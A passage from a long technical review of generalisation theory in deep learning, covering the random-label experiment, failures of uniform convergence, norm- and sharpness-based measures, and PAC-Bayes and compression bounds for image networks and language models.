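Regularisation did not prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay, Inception v3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was Alexnet on CIFAR-10, which failed to fit random labels with weight decay. But weight decay can't be the reason Alexnet generalises, since the network scored 79.66% on true labels with augmentation alone and 81.22% with augmentation and weight decay.

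Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. Whether their results support "not necessary" depends on what counts as small. On true labels without regularisation, the gap was about 14 points for the small Inception, but 40 for Inception v3 on ImageNet and 48 for the plain network with three hidden layers. These networks do much better than guessing, but they overfit badly by the definition used in generalisation bounds. Sullivan's modellers are right to regularise. The results show only that regularisation isn't the main reason why the same architecture predicts well when trained on true labels and not at all when trained on random ones.

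### Which bounds the experiment rules out

There is a four-step argument against any bound whose value depends only on the hypothesis class, the training images, their number and the training algorithm, and not on the labels.

1. The ceiling is the same for the small Inception trained on true labels and on random ones, because nothing it depends on has changed.
2. When labels are random and independent of the images, every function has a population error of 90%. The network's training error was 0%, so its gap was 0.9.
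3. The bound must hold, with high probability, for every distribution, including this one. Its ceiling must therefore be at least 0.9.
4. On true labels, the ceiling is then also at least 0.9. It guarantees only that a network with no training errors does no worse than guessing, when its actual error was about 14%.

This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations, because both ignore the labels. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change a learner's predictions in the worst case. Counting the network's functions more carefully might reduce the ceiling of 19, but no proof can bring a correct bound of this type below 0.9.

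The set of functions that training can reach must be large, because it includes functions that memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues call the size of this set the effective capacity. If it were small, classical theory would apply even if the network could compute many other functions that training never reaches. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a small reachable set would also keep training error close to population error on random labels. Population error there is 90%, and training error was almost zero.

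However, this set includes every network that training could reach on any labels. The networks it reaches on true labels may be a much smaller set, and the random-label experiment does not measure that set's capacity. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) describes settings in which the bound is vacuous even when the class is restricted to this smaller set.

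The argument also does not apply to bounds that depend on the labels or on the learned function. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) sets out a general form of bound in which a capacity term limits the gap. This term could depend, for example, on the size of the trained weights or on how confidently the network separates the categories. Such a bound might limit the gap to 0.2 after training on true labels and to 0.95 after training on random ones, and the experiment would be consistent with both. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) derives a bound of this kind from how far a trained network can be compressed.

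The theorems remain valid. Under the finite-class bound, a small class is enough to guarantee a small gap, but these networks have a large class. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the theory's guarantees cover the worst possible distribution, so a large class may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice. The classical theory does not explain why it does.

The experiment is also a problem for the inductive learning hypothesis on which Sullivan relies. The same architecture fitted the same 50,000 images perfectly with true labels and with random ones, but only the network trained on true labels could classify new images. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a sample of 50,000 is "sufficiently large" for true labels and not for random ones. But then modellers cannot tell from the fit or the number of examples whether a sample is large enough, and they find out from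 the test score.

### Whether the paper ended the classical theory

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues republished the paper with a short survey of later research. They also softened their claim that the results rule out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as possible explanations, writing instead that the results rule out "several standard generalization bounds". The survey covers tighter bounds, research on which solutions training favours, and evidence that fitting noisy data exactly need not ruin predictions.

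They compared the state of the field with the 1960s, when researchers proved that the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, generalises if some linear rule labels all the data correctly. Nobody had an equally satisfying theorem for networks with many non-linear layers. They wrote that a full mathematical account remained challenging despite significant progress.

The debate resumed in April 2026. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes researchers in early 2016 as cautiously optimistic that they could find a sense in which realistic networks were simple and derive useful bounds from it. According to the post, the random-label results ended that optimism. Its author concedes that the title exaggerates and that the random-label paper left many theoretical approaches untouched. The body of the post limits its claim to complexity measures that depend on the class and on properties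 of the algorithm unrelated to the data. The four-step argument supports no broader claim.

The author's follow-up, *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, goes further, arguing that the 2016 results showed that no argument from the simplicity of the hypothesis class could explain generalisation. It treats Nagarajan and Kolter's paper as finally defeating attempts to rescue the theory. Within days the author partly retreated in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, having come to find mathematical studies of networks with infinite width or depth more interesting than expected. The retreat does not extend to capacity bounds.

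The occasion for the retreat was a sceptical review of a much more optimistic paper. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory describing important properties and statistics of training is already emerging. Such a theory could succeed even if every capacity bound for large networks were vacuous, so the paper's optimism is compatible with the verdict on the classical approach.

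*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) offers a more direct challenge by defending the use of generalisation bounds for large networks. It points out that the union bound does not require treating all functions equally. Before seeing the data, one can assign more of the accepted risk to functions one considers likely, which gives those functions a lower ceiling. The bound then depends on which functions are considered likely rather than on how many there are. The paper reports that such methods have produced non-vacuous bounds for models with millions and even billions of weights.

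Much of the disagreement over the random-label experiment is about what counts as classical theory. If the term means uniform convergence over everything a network could learn, the experiment showed that classical theory cannot explain why networks like those tested generalise. If it includes every bound built on Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the experiment showed only that a useful bound must take account of the labels or the trained network.

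## Norms, margins and sharpness measured on the trained network

After the random-label experiment, many researchers switched from measuring everything a network could learn to measuring the network that training had found. They hoped that networks trained on true labels would be measurably simpler, for example by having smaller weights or separating the categories more clearly.

### Margins and spectral norms

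A network's margin on an example is the score it gives the correct category minus the highest score it gives any other. For example, if a digit classifier is given an image of a 3 and its two highest scores are 9 for "3" and 6 for "8", the margin is 3. A negative margin means the network misclassified the example.

A large margin suggests a reliable answer only if small changes to the image can't change the scores much. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. Many networks also use a non-linear function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it can't stretch the difference. The product of all the layers' spectral norms therefore limits how much a given change to the image can change the scores.

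Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this idea into a generalisation bound. Apart from logarithmic factors, it has the following form, where C is a constant:

R(f) ≤ (share of training examples with a margin of at most γ) + C × (B / γ√n) × P × M

- γ is a margin that the user chooses. A higher γ shrinks the second term, but more training examples then fall short of it.
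- B is the maximum length of an input, treated as a list of numbers.
- P is the product of the spectral norms, ‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_d‖₂, where W_k contains the weights of layer k.
- M measures how far training moved the weights from their starting values Z_k. It equals ( Σ (‖W_k − Z_k‖₂,₁ / ‖W_k‖₂)^(2/3) )^(3/2), where the (2,1)-norm in the numerator adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, but the product P can grow exponentially with depth. If each of ten layers can double a difference, P is 1,024. With 50,000 training images, B = γ and C = M = 1, the second term is about 4.6, so the bound is vacuous.

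Defenders of such bounds often reply that the constants are unnecessarily large and that a bound can still identify what matters for generalisation. If so, networks with a higher P × M / γ should have larger generalisation gaps, which researchers can test by training many networks and comparing them.

### Different weights, same function

Very different weights can compute the same function, which is a problem for any measure calculated from weights. For example, suppose a network has one input x, one hidden ReLU node and one output. The hidden node multiplies x by 2 and the output multiplies the result by 3, so the network returns 6x when x is positive and zero when x is negative. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives weights of 20 and 0.3. The network still computes the same function, but the sum of the squared weights rises from 13 to about 400.

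The path norm avoids this problem. For each route from an input to an output, it multiplies the weights along the route and squares the product, then adds up the results. The example has one route, so the path norm is 36 before and after the change. The product of the spectral norms also stays at 6, but the distance from the starting weights changes. Multiplying only the last layer by 10 makes every score, and therefore every margin, ten times as large without changing any prediction. This is why the spectral bound divides by the margin.

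Sharpness measures how much the training error rises when the weights are perturbed. The idea that less sharp networks generalise better is older than deep learning, but attracted new interest when researchers found that training with large batches led to sharper networks with higher test error. But rescaling affects sharpness too. Subtracting 0.3 from the second weight reduces the output by a tenth in the original network and to zero in the rescaled one. A magnitude-aware version of sharpness perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, so the perturbation has the same effect on both networks.

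### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures. They varied seven settings, such as depth, width, learning rate and dropout, using three values for each, and trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeating the runs and adding a dataset of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at about the same low training loss, because differences in loss would have helped to predict the generalisation gap.

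Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by its rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. This score can mislead, because a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. On this stricter score, the depth-only measure gets 0.11.

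| Measure, on CIFAR-10 | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation was negative for all seven settings. Dropout, which Sullivan cites as an example of what modellers know, usually made the gap smaller but the norms larger, so it does not help by keeping these norms small.

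Magnitude-aware sharpness did best. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the true generalisation gap after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the gap. When only one setting varied, magnitude-aware sharpness ranked networks slightly better than the noisy gap did. This is impressive for a number calculated without test images, but the networks were all fairly small convolutional image classifiers, trained without data augmentation.

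Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging across cases, because a theory that explains generalisation should not predict the wrong direction in some cases, even if it does well in others. They varied the learning rate, depth, width, amount of training data and dataset, and looked for the comparison on which each measure did worst. For each comparison they trained ten networks with one group of settings and ten with a single setting changed, which gave 100 pairs. They discarded differences too small to distinguish from noise.

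In about 1.6 million evaluations of 24 measures, every measure predicted the wrong direction for all the pairs in at least one comparison. The effects of changing depth were especially hard to predict. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth varied, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. Width was difficult because it hardly affected the generalisation gap, and filtering out noise left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

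Rejecting a measure for one complete failure is harsh when it faces so many comparisons, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope. Some results held under both methods. The path norm and measures of sharpness under random perturbations did fairly well on average, and spectral measures did badly.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that the measure explains the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between two categories. It chooses the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and a valid bound on its error rises with the size of those weights. If someone divided the weights by ten after training, the formula for the bound would return a tenth of its former value, but every prediction, and therefore the error, would stay the same.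 Small weights chosen in training are a sign that the data were easy to separate.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

A good bound should also fall as the training set grows, since more data usually reduces the error. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, but the spectral bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as many images would cut the error by about 70% and make the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds performed better when the networks were trained on larger batches.

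*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers whether networks have unusual margins only near their training examples, but reports no strong evidence that this is the cause. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem is uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all these bounds. They support this with a simple classifier that generalises well even though uniform convergence can't show that it does.

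Each input in their example has a short signal, which reveals the correct label (+1 or −1), and a very long list of random noise values. The learner starts with every weight at zero and, for each training example, adds the input multiplied by its label to the weights. It classifies a new input by multiplying each value by its weight, adding the results and checking whether the sum is positive or negative.

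Suppose there are 100 training examples and 102,400 noise values per input. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct answer. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, because it is independent of the noise in the weights. The classifier therefore misclassifies about one new input in 30,000. On a training input, the noise contributes a further 32 towards the correct answer, because the learner added that same noise to the weights.

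Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while keeping the signals and labels, makes the noise contribute 32 towards the wrong answer. The signal still contributes only 4, so the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. Yet the reversed set is exactly as likely to occur as the original, since positive and negative noise are equally common.

A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every function in a class on nearly every training set. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as they can, including only functions that the learner would produce from the training sets the bound covers. If the bound holds with at least 75% probability, those sets make up at least three quarters of the total probability. Their reversed versions do too, so the two groups must overlap, and the bound covers both some training set and its reversal. The function learned from that set has an error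 of 100% on the reversal and almost 0% over the whole distribution, so the bound on the gap between these errors must be nearly 1.

The result applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error and the population error can differ in either direction. It would not apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the population error can exceed the training error. But Nagarajan and Kolter argue that existing techniques aren't truly one-sided, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually present as one-sided.

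They also found the effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden nodes, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 points to 65,000, the test error fell steadily. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of them wrong. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training data. These irregularities rarely affect new examples, but they make uniform convergence fail.

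### Bounding a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the method fails when applied directly to such a classifier. They propose applying it to a surrogate, a related predictor that depends less on the details of the training data. The gap of the original classifier f is then the sum of three parts, where Q is the surrogate:

gap of f = [R(f) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − Rₙ(Q)] + [Rₙ(Q) − Rₙ(f)]

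Uniform convergence has to bound only the middle part, which is the surrogate's own generalisation gap. The other two parts compare the surrogate with the original, one on new data and the other on the training data.

One of their examples uses strings of zeros and ones, labelled according to whether at least half the digits are zeros. The learned classifier correctly labels every string except those made by flipping every digit of a training string. Such strings almost never occur, so its population error is tiny. But a training set made up of these flipped strings is as likely as the original, and the classifier mislabels every string in it, so uniform convergence fails as before.

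To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues treat the first few digits of every training string as unknown and average over the classifiers that could have resulted. The average has the same expected population error as the original, so the first of the three parts is zero. With 1,000 training strings of 100 digits each, treating 20 digits as unknown is enough for their formula to bound the expected gap at about 1.4%.

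This restores a role for uniform convergence, but a smaller one. Nagarajan and Kolter had already noted that deleting their classifier's noise weights would give it a good bound, but objected that this would not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues reply, in effect, that uniform convergence can explain part of the result and other arguments can explain the rest. In their examples they can write down the learned predictor exactly, which makes a suitable surrogate much easier to find than it would be for an image network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also remarks that such attempts to rescue uniform convergence require either a surrogate or a restricted setting.

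### How tight a bound can be

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that for overparameterised models, no bound calculated from the training data and the learned function can be uniformly tight. A uniformly tight bound is close to the population error for all learning algorithms and all distributions.

Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no training questions perfectly. It might also answer every other question correctly, or the correct answers to the other questions might have been set by coin toss, in which case it would get about half of them wrong. The network and the training data could be identical in both cases, so a bound on error computed from them would be identical too. To be valid in the coin-toss case, the bound must be about 50% or more, which is far too high if the network is always right.

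Bounds that also depend on the learning algorithm still have this problem. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm achieves good accuracy on certain distributions, no bound can be uniformly tight for it in the overparameterised setting. They stress that their results are open to other interpretations. The theorems still allow a bound that is tight for photographs and loose for coin tosses. But anyone who proposes such a bound has to say which distributions it is meant for, and the measures in Jiang and colleagues' study contain no information about the distribution beyond what the training set provides.

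### One network, many path norms

The path norm did better than most measures in the large comparisons. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined it more closely by training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They changed only the optimiser, which is the rule that turns error gradients into weight changes, or the learning rate, which sets the size of those changes.

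| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as training data increases |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | Near 0.1, with no consistent direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls about ten-thousandfold |

The three versions had almost the same test error. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not help, and the measure kept changing after the network had fitted every training image, rising with Adam at the higher learning rate and slowly falling with stochastic gradient descent. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis gave some of the images wrong labels, which makes the task harder. A tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the relationship between the path norm and the share of wrong labels.

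Rescaling neighbouring layers does not change the path norm, so such rescaling cannot be the reason. But ResNet-50 also contains normalisation layers, which bring the values passing through them to a standard size. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer can change the path norm without changing the network's output. Zhang and Louis prove that, for networks of this kind, a training run with a fixed learning rate has an exact counterpart with an exponentially increasing one. The networks in the two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second can become far larger.

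A PAC-Bayes measure that is less sensitive to the optimiser gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the network's error differs greatly between them. A measure can therefore be stable across optimisers and still not reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

Zhang and Louis consider the objection that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser influences which function the network learns. They agree, but say the measure should not respond when the predictions and test error stay essentially the same. Their experiments with different optimisers don't fully settle this, since two networks can have equal test errors and still make different mistakes. The theorem about matched training runs is more convincing, because those runs produce exactly the same function.

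Researchers have tried to repair the older measures, for instance by taking account of margins or the size of the weights, but Zhang and Louis report that they tested several repaired versions and still found reversals. The measure they prefer is based on the functions an architecture tends to produce with random weights, so it leaves out most of what training does. They concede this limitation and describe the measure as a tool for calibration.

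### A measure based on learned features

Li and Xu (2026) are much more optimistic. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, they claim that a new measure sharply explains generalisation without the faults of bounds based on norms or the number of weights. They look at the network's features rather than the size of its weights. Features are the values that each layer passes on when the network processes the training data. For example, if the values of a layer's 512 nodes nearly always rise and fall together in a few patterns, the layer's effective dimension is roughly the number of patterns that matter.

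Leaving out constants and some technical conditions, their bound is:

gap ≤ √( (1/n) × Σ (d_l + d_(l−1)) × e_(l−1) )

Here d_l is the number of nodes in layer l, e_(l−1) is the effective dimension of the features entering it, and the sum runs over all layers. A layer that connects 512 nodes to 512 others has 262,144 weights, but if its incoming features have an effective dimension of 5, it adds only 1,024 × 5 = 5,120 to the sum. For three such layers and 50,000 training examples, the ceiling is about 0.55, compared with 4.0 if each layer added its full number of weights. A ceiling of 0.55 is still far above the gap of a good network.

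Li and Xu report that the measure falls as networks get larger, that training compresses the features, and that stochastic gradient descent tends to find networks with low values. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective dimension close to zero. This is promising because earlier measures often rose when larger networks generalised better. But the theory covers fully connected networks, and a ResNet is convolutional. A measure that follows one trend well may also fail elsewhere. The path norm did very well on depth in Jiang and colleagues' study but later failed other tests.

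The version of the theorem that holds without extra conditions uses features from both the training sample and the whole population, which nobody can observe. To calculate the bound from training data alone, one has to assume that the main patterns in the sample match those in the population closely enough. Li and Xu call verifying this assumption from general properties of the features a substantive open problem.

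The assumption is close to what the bound is supposed to establish. If a network has memorised its training images, the features it computes for them may differ from those it computes for new images, and a low effective dimension on the training set would then be misleading. Until someone can verify the condition for real networks, "sharply explained" is too strong. Li and Xu's account of what well-generalising networks have in common is plausible but still needs the kind of testing that exposed the weaknesses of the path norm.

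## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* points out that a generalisation bound can divide its allowed probability of failure unequally among functions, as long as someone fixes the shares before seeing the data. This makes useful upper bounds on the error possible for some networks with millions of weights.

### From shares of risk to file sizes

Let P(h) be the share of the risk that goes to function h, and let all the shares add up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality for errors in one direction is:

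Pr( R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Function h may fail with probability δP(h), so set the right-hand side equal to δP(h) and solve for ε. By the union bound, the chance that any function exceeds its own ceiling is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class therefore satisfies:

R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If all |H| functions have equal shares, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|, as in the finite-class bound.

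File size offers one way to choose the shares. Suppose the engineers agree on a file format for networks in which no complete file is the beginning of another. They give a network whose file has L(h) bits a share of 2^(−L(h)). Tossing a coin for each bit would produce that file with exactly this probability. The tosses cannot produce two different files, because neither is the beginning of the other, so the shares add up to at most 1. The result is a compression bound:

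R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≤ √( (L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

For example, suppose the engineers train a network on 50,000 images and compress it to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. At 95% confidence, the ceiling on the gap is:

√( (5,545 + 3) / 100,000 ) ≈ 0.236

The compressed network's population error is therefore at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. File size accounts for nearly all of this bound, and raising the confidence to 99.9% would add less than a hundredth of a point. Lowering the bound to 10 points would require a file of about 180 bytes. The bound is vacuous above about 18,000 bytes, which is only about one bit for every eleven weights in the small Inception network.

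Unlike VC dimension, a network's file size can depend on the labels. Anyone who has the training images and a network that fits every label can recover the labels by running the network on the images. A set of 50,000 random labels with ten options each contains about 166,000 bits of information, so on average no format fixed in advance can use fewer bits to describe a network that fits them. At that size, the ceiling on the gap between training and test error is about 107 percentage points, which is consistent with the actual gap of 90.

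As with the finite-class bound, the functions don't have to be simple. The engineers could reserve the shortest file for an arbitrary lookup table, but they have to choose the format before training, because otherwise they could give any network they liked a one-bit file.

### Averaging over many networks

A file that specifies every weight precisely often contains more detail than necessary, because many nearby settings would do equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this by covering a whole distribution of networks. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and Bayes refers to the use of a preference fixed before seeing the data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution Q:

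R(Q) ≤ Rₙ(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

- P, the prior, is a distribution over networks that does not depend on the training data.
- Q, the posterior, is a distribution over networks that the engineers may choose after training.
- R(Q) and Rₙ(Q) are the average population error and average training error of networks drawn at random from Q.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q favours networks that P makes unlikely.
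- ln(2√n/δ) is the cost of the confidence level, about 9 for 50,000 images and 95% confidence.

Suppose P gives 1,024 networks equal probability. If Q always selects the same one, the divergence is ln 1,024, or about 6.9, the same as the corresponding term in the weighted union bound. If 256 of the networks fit the data equally well and Q spreads its probability evenly over them, the divergence is only ln 4, or about 1.4. The bound is therefore better for a network whose weights can change a lot without raising the training error.

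### Handwritten digits and photographs

Langford and Rich Caruana had applied this idea to networks with two hidden nodes. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended it to networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights. They trained the networks on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST to tell 0–4 from 5–9.

After ordinary training, they gave each weight its own normal distribution, and these together made up Q. The prior P was a normal distribution centred on the random starting weights. They then used a further 200,000 training steps to adjust the centre and spread of each distribution in Q to make the bound as small as possible. The table shows the results for a network with one hidden layer of 600 nodes.

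| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network: training error | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary network: test error | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Randomised network: training error | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Randomised network: test error | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the randomised network's error | 16.1% | Over 100% |

A divergence of 5,144 adds as much to the bound as a file of about 930 bytes would, although the network has 471,000 weights. The formula above would give a bound of about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy got 16.1% from a version that is tighter when training error is low. Their bounds for all networks trained on true labels were between 16% and 22%. A bound computed from held-out images was about 3%.

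These bounds limit the average error of a randomised network, which draws new weights from a distribution for each prediction. They do not limit the error of the ordinary network at or near the centre of that distribution. Dziugaite and Roy found that the original weights stayed close to the centre, which makes a connection between the two networks plausible. They also wrote that going from a randomised network back to a single one may require additional structure.

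In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used standard compression software instead. For MNIST, they started with a convolutional network of 431,000 weights, set all but 1.5% of them to zero, and rounded the rest to a few permitted values. The file listing the positions and values of the remaining weights took up 8.1 kilobytes, and adding random noise to the weights reduced the effective size to 6.2 kilobytes. The resulting bound on error, now for all ten digits, was 46%.

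For ImageNet, the effective size was 350 kilobytes and the bound on the error was 96.5%. Guessing among 1,000 categories gives an error of 99.9%, so the bound is only just non-vacuous. The compressed network's actual error on validation images was about 40%. The simple formula would have given a bound of more than 120%, but Zhou and colleagues got below 100% by using a version of the PAC-Bayes theorem that is much tighter for large files. As before, the guarantee covers a stand-in, here a compressed network with noise added to its weights.

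In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues achieved much stronger compression in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained only a small set of numbers, rounded them to a few values, and used a fixed rule to compute all the network's weights from them. For MNIST, this reduced the file to 0.38 kilobytes and the error bound to 11.55%. They also obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for CIFAR-10 with a data-independent prior. On ImageNet, cutting the file size by 87% lowered the bound only from 96.5% to 94.1%. These bounds apply to the compressed networks, not to networks trained in the usual way.

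### Language models

Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models in two 2024 papers. A language model predicts the next word, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next word. This loss can be arbitrarily large, but Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed range. Bazinet and colleagues describe the solution, which is to keep every word's probability above some minimum. If the minimum is one in a million, the loss cannot exceed about 13.8.

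Than and Phan (2025) report in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that the two papers gave non-vacuous bounds for models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2 by combining compression, rounding and further training. They object that these guarantees cover modified models. In general, nothing limits how much the original model's error differs from the modified model's.

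This problem does not arise when people adapt a language model by changing its instructions, or prompt, instead of its weights, because the description then only has to specify a short text. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used a language model as the prior, so a prompt has a shorter description if the model assigns it a higher probability. Their task was to identify hate speech, with at most 160 labelled comments for each prompt.

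A search for the prompt with the lowest bound found "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to encode. The bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. A search for the highest training accuracy found a much longer prompt. Its training error was lower, but its test error was 14.1% and its bound was vacuous. Madras and colleagues also report that earlier researchers, with more data, had obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error for prompts that classify ImageNet photographs. These bounds apply to the prompt that people actually use. They are possible because the model can already do most of the task, and they don't explain how it acquired that ability.

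*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) reports bounds for a more demanding kind of adaptation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes correct answers more likely. The researchers applied this method to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries.

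Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" version of the model with a fairly large number of adjustable weights. They then trained a "student", made up of the original model plus an update computed from 3,984 numbers, to match the teacher's word probabilities. Each of these numbers is rounded to one of five values. The file describes only this update and is between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long, depending on the task. The model uses random numbers to choose its words, so it can give different answers to the same problem. Zhu and colleagues treat these random numbers as part of the input, so the answer is a fixed function of the input and they can apply Hoeffding's inequality.

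For database queries, the file is almost exactly as large as in the 1,000-byte example. But there are 2.5 million training problems instead of 50,000 images, so the file's size lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 4 percentage points instead of 24. Estimating the student's accuracy from a sample of the training problems lowers the guarantee by about 2 more points. Across the four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format, which the checkers enforced strictly.

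The guarantee covers the student, which kept between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy, but not the teacher. The proof also assumes the original model was fixed before the training problems were drawn. Many of these problems come from public collections, so Qwen's developers may already have trained on some of them. If they did, the prior depends on the data and the proof no longer applies. For problems from another field, Zhu and colleagues give a bound without the compression term, but it requires labelled examples not used in training, which makes it a test-set interval.

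### Guarantees for the unmodified network

Than and Phan claim a bound that applies to unmodified trained networks. They divide the space of possible examples into regions and count the training examples in each. They tested 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 600 million weights, and report non-vacuous bounds for all of them. For one large network, the bound on the error was 30%, and the error on validation images was 20%.

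This theorem cannot be correct as stated. It explicitly allows the model to depend on the training data, and in its computable version every term except the training error depends only on the regions and the counts. A program that memorises the training images would therefore get the same ceiling on the gap between its training and test error as a good network. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images spread evenly over 200 regions, the ceiling is about 28 percentage points at 98% confidence, but the program's actual gap would be about 99.9 points. The error may lie in a central step of the proof, which replaces the trained model with a fixed one. Bazinet and colleagues also reject the claim, listing the guarantees as vacuous.

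Bazinet and colleagues take a different approach, using a simpler surrogate network. If the original network f misclassifies an image, then either the surrogate h also misclassifies it or the two networks disagree. It follows that:

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr( f(x) ≠ h(x) )

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the surrogate's error. Estimating how often the surrogate disagrees with the original network requires new images but no labels. Suppose the surrogate has a certified error of at most 12% and disagrees with the original on 300 of 10,000 new images. Hoeffding's inequality limits the true disagreement rate to about 4.2%, so the original's error is at most about 16.2%. If each of the two bounds has a 5% risk of failure, the overall confidence is 90%.

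This result applies to the unmodified network. It also correctly gives a poor bound for the program that memorises images, because that program would disagree with any good surrogate on most new images. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to language models that judge whether product reviews are positive. Its main practical advantage over a test set is that it uses unlabelled examples, which are cheaper to obtain than labelled ones. If labels are available for the new images, a test-set interval will usually be much tighter.

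### Whether a tight bound explains generalisation

Hardly anyone needs these bounds to certify a network's error, since testing it on a few thousand labelled images usually gives a tighter bound. They are mainly of interest as explanations of generalisation. Dziugaite and Roy argue that a bound has to be non-vacuous to explain generalisation, because a theorem that allows an error of 100% does not establish that a network generalises. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* goes further and presents tightness as a reason to think that compressibility explains generalisation.

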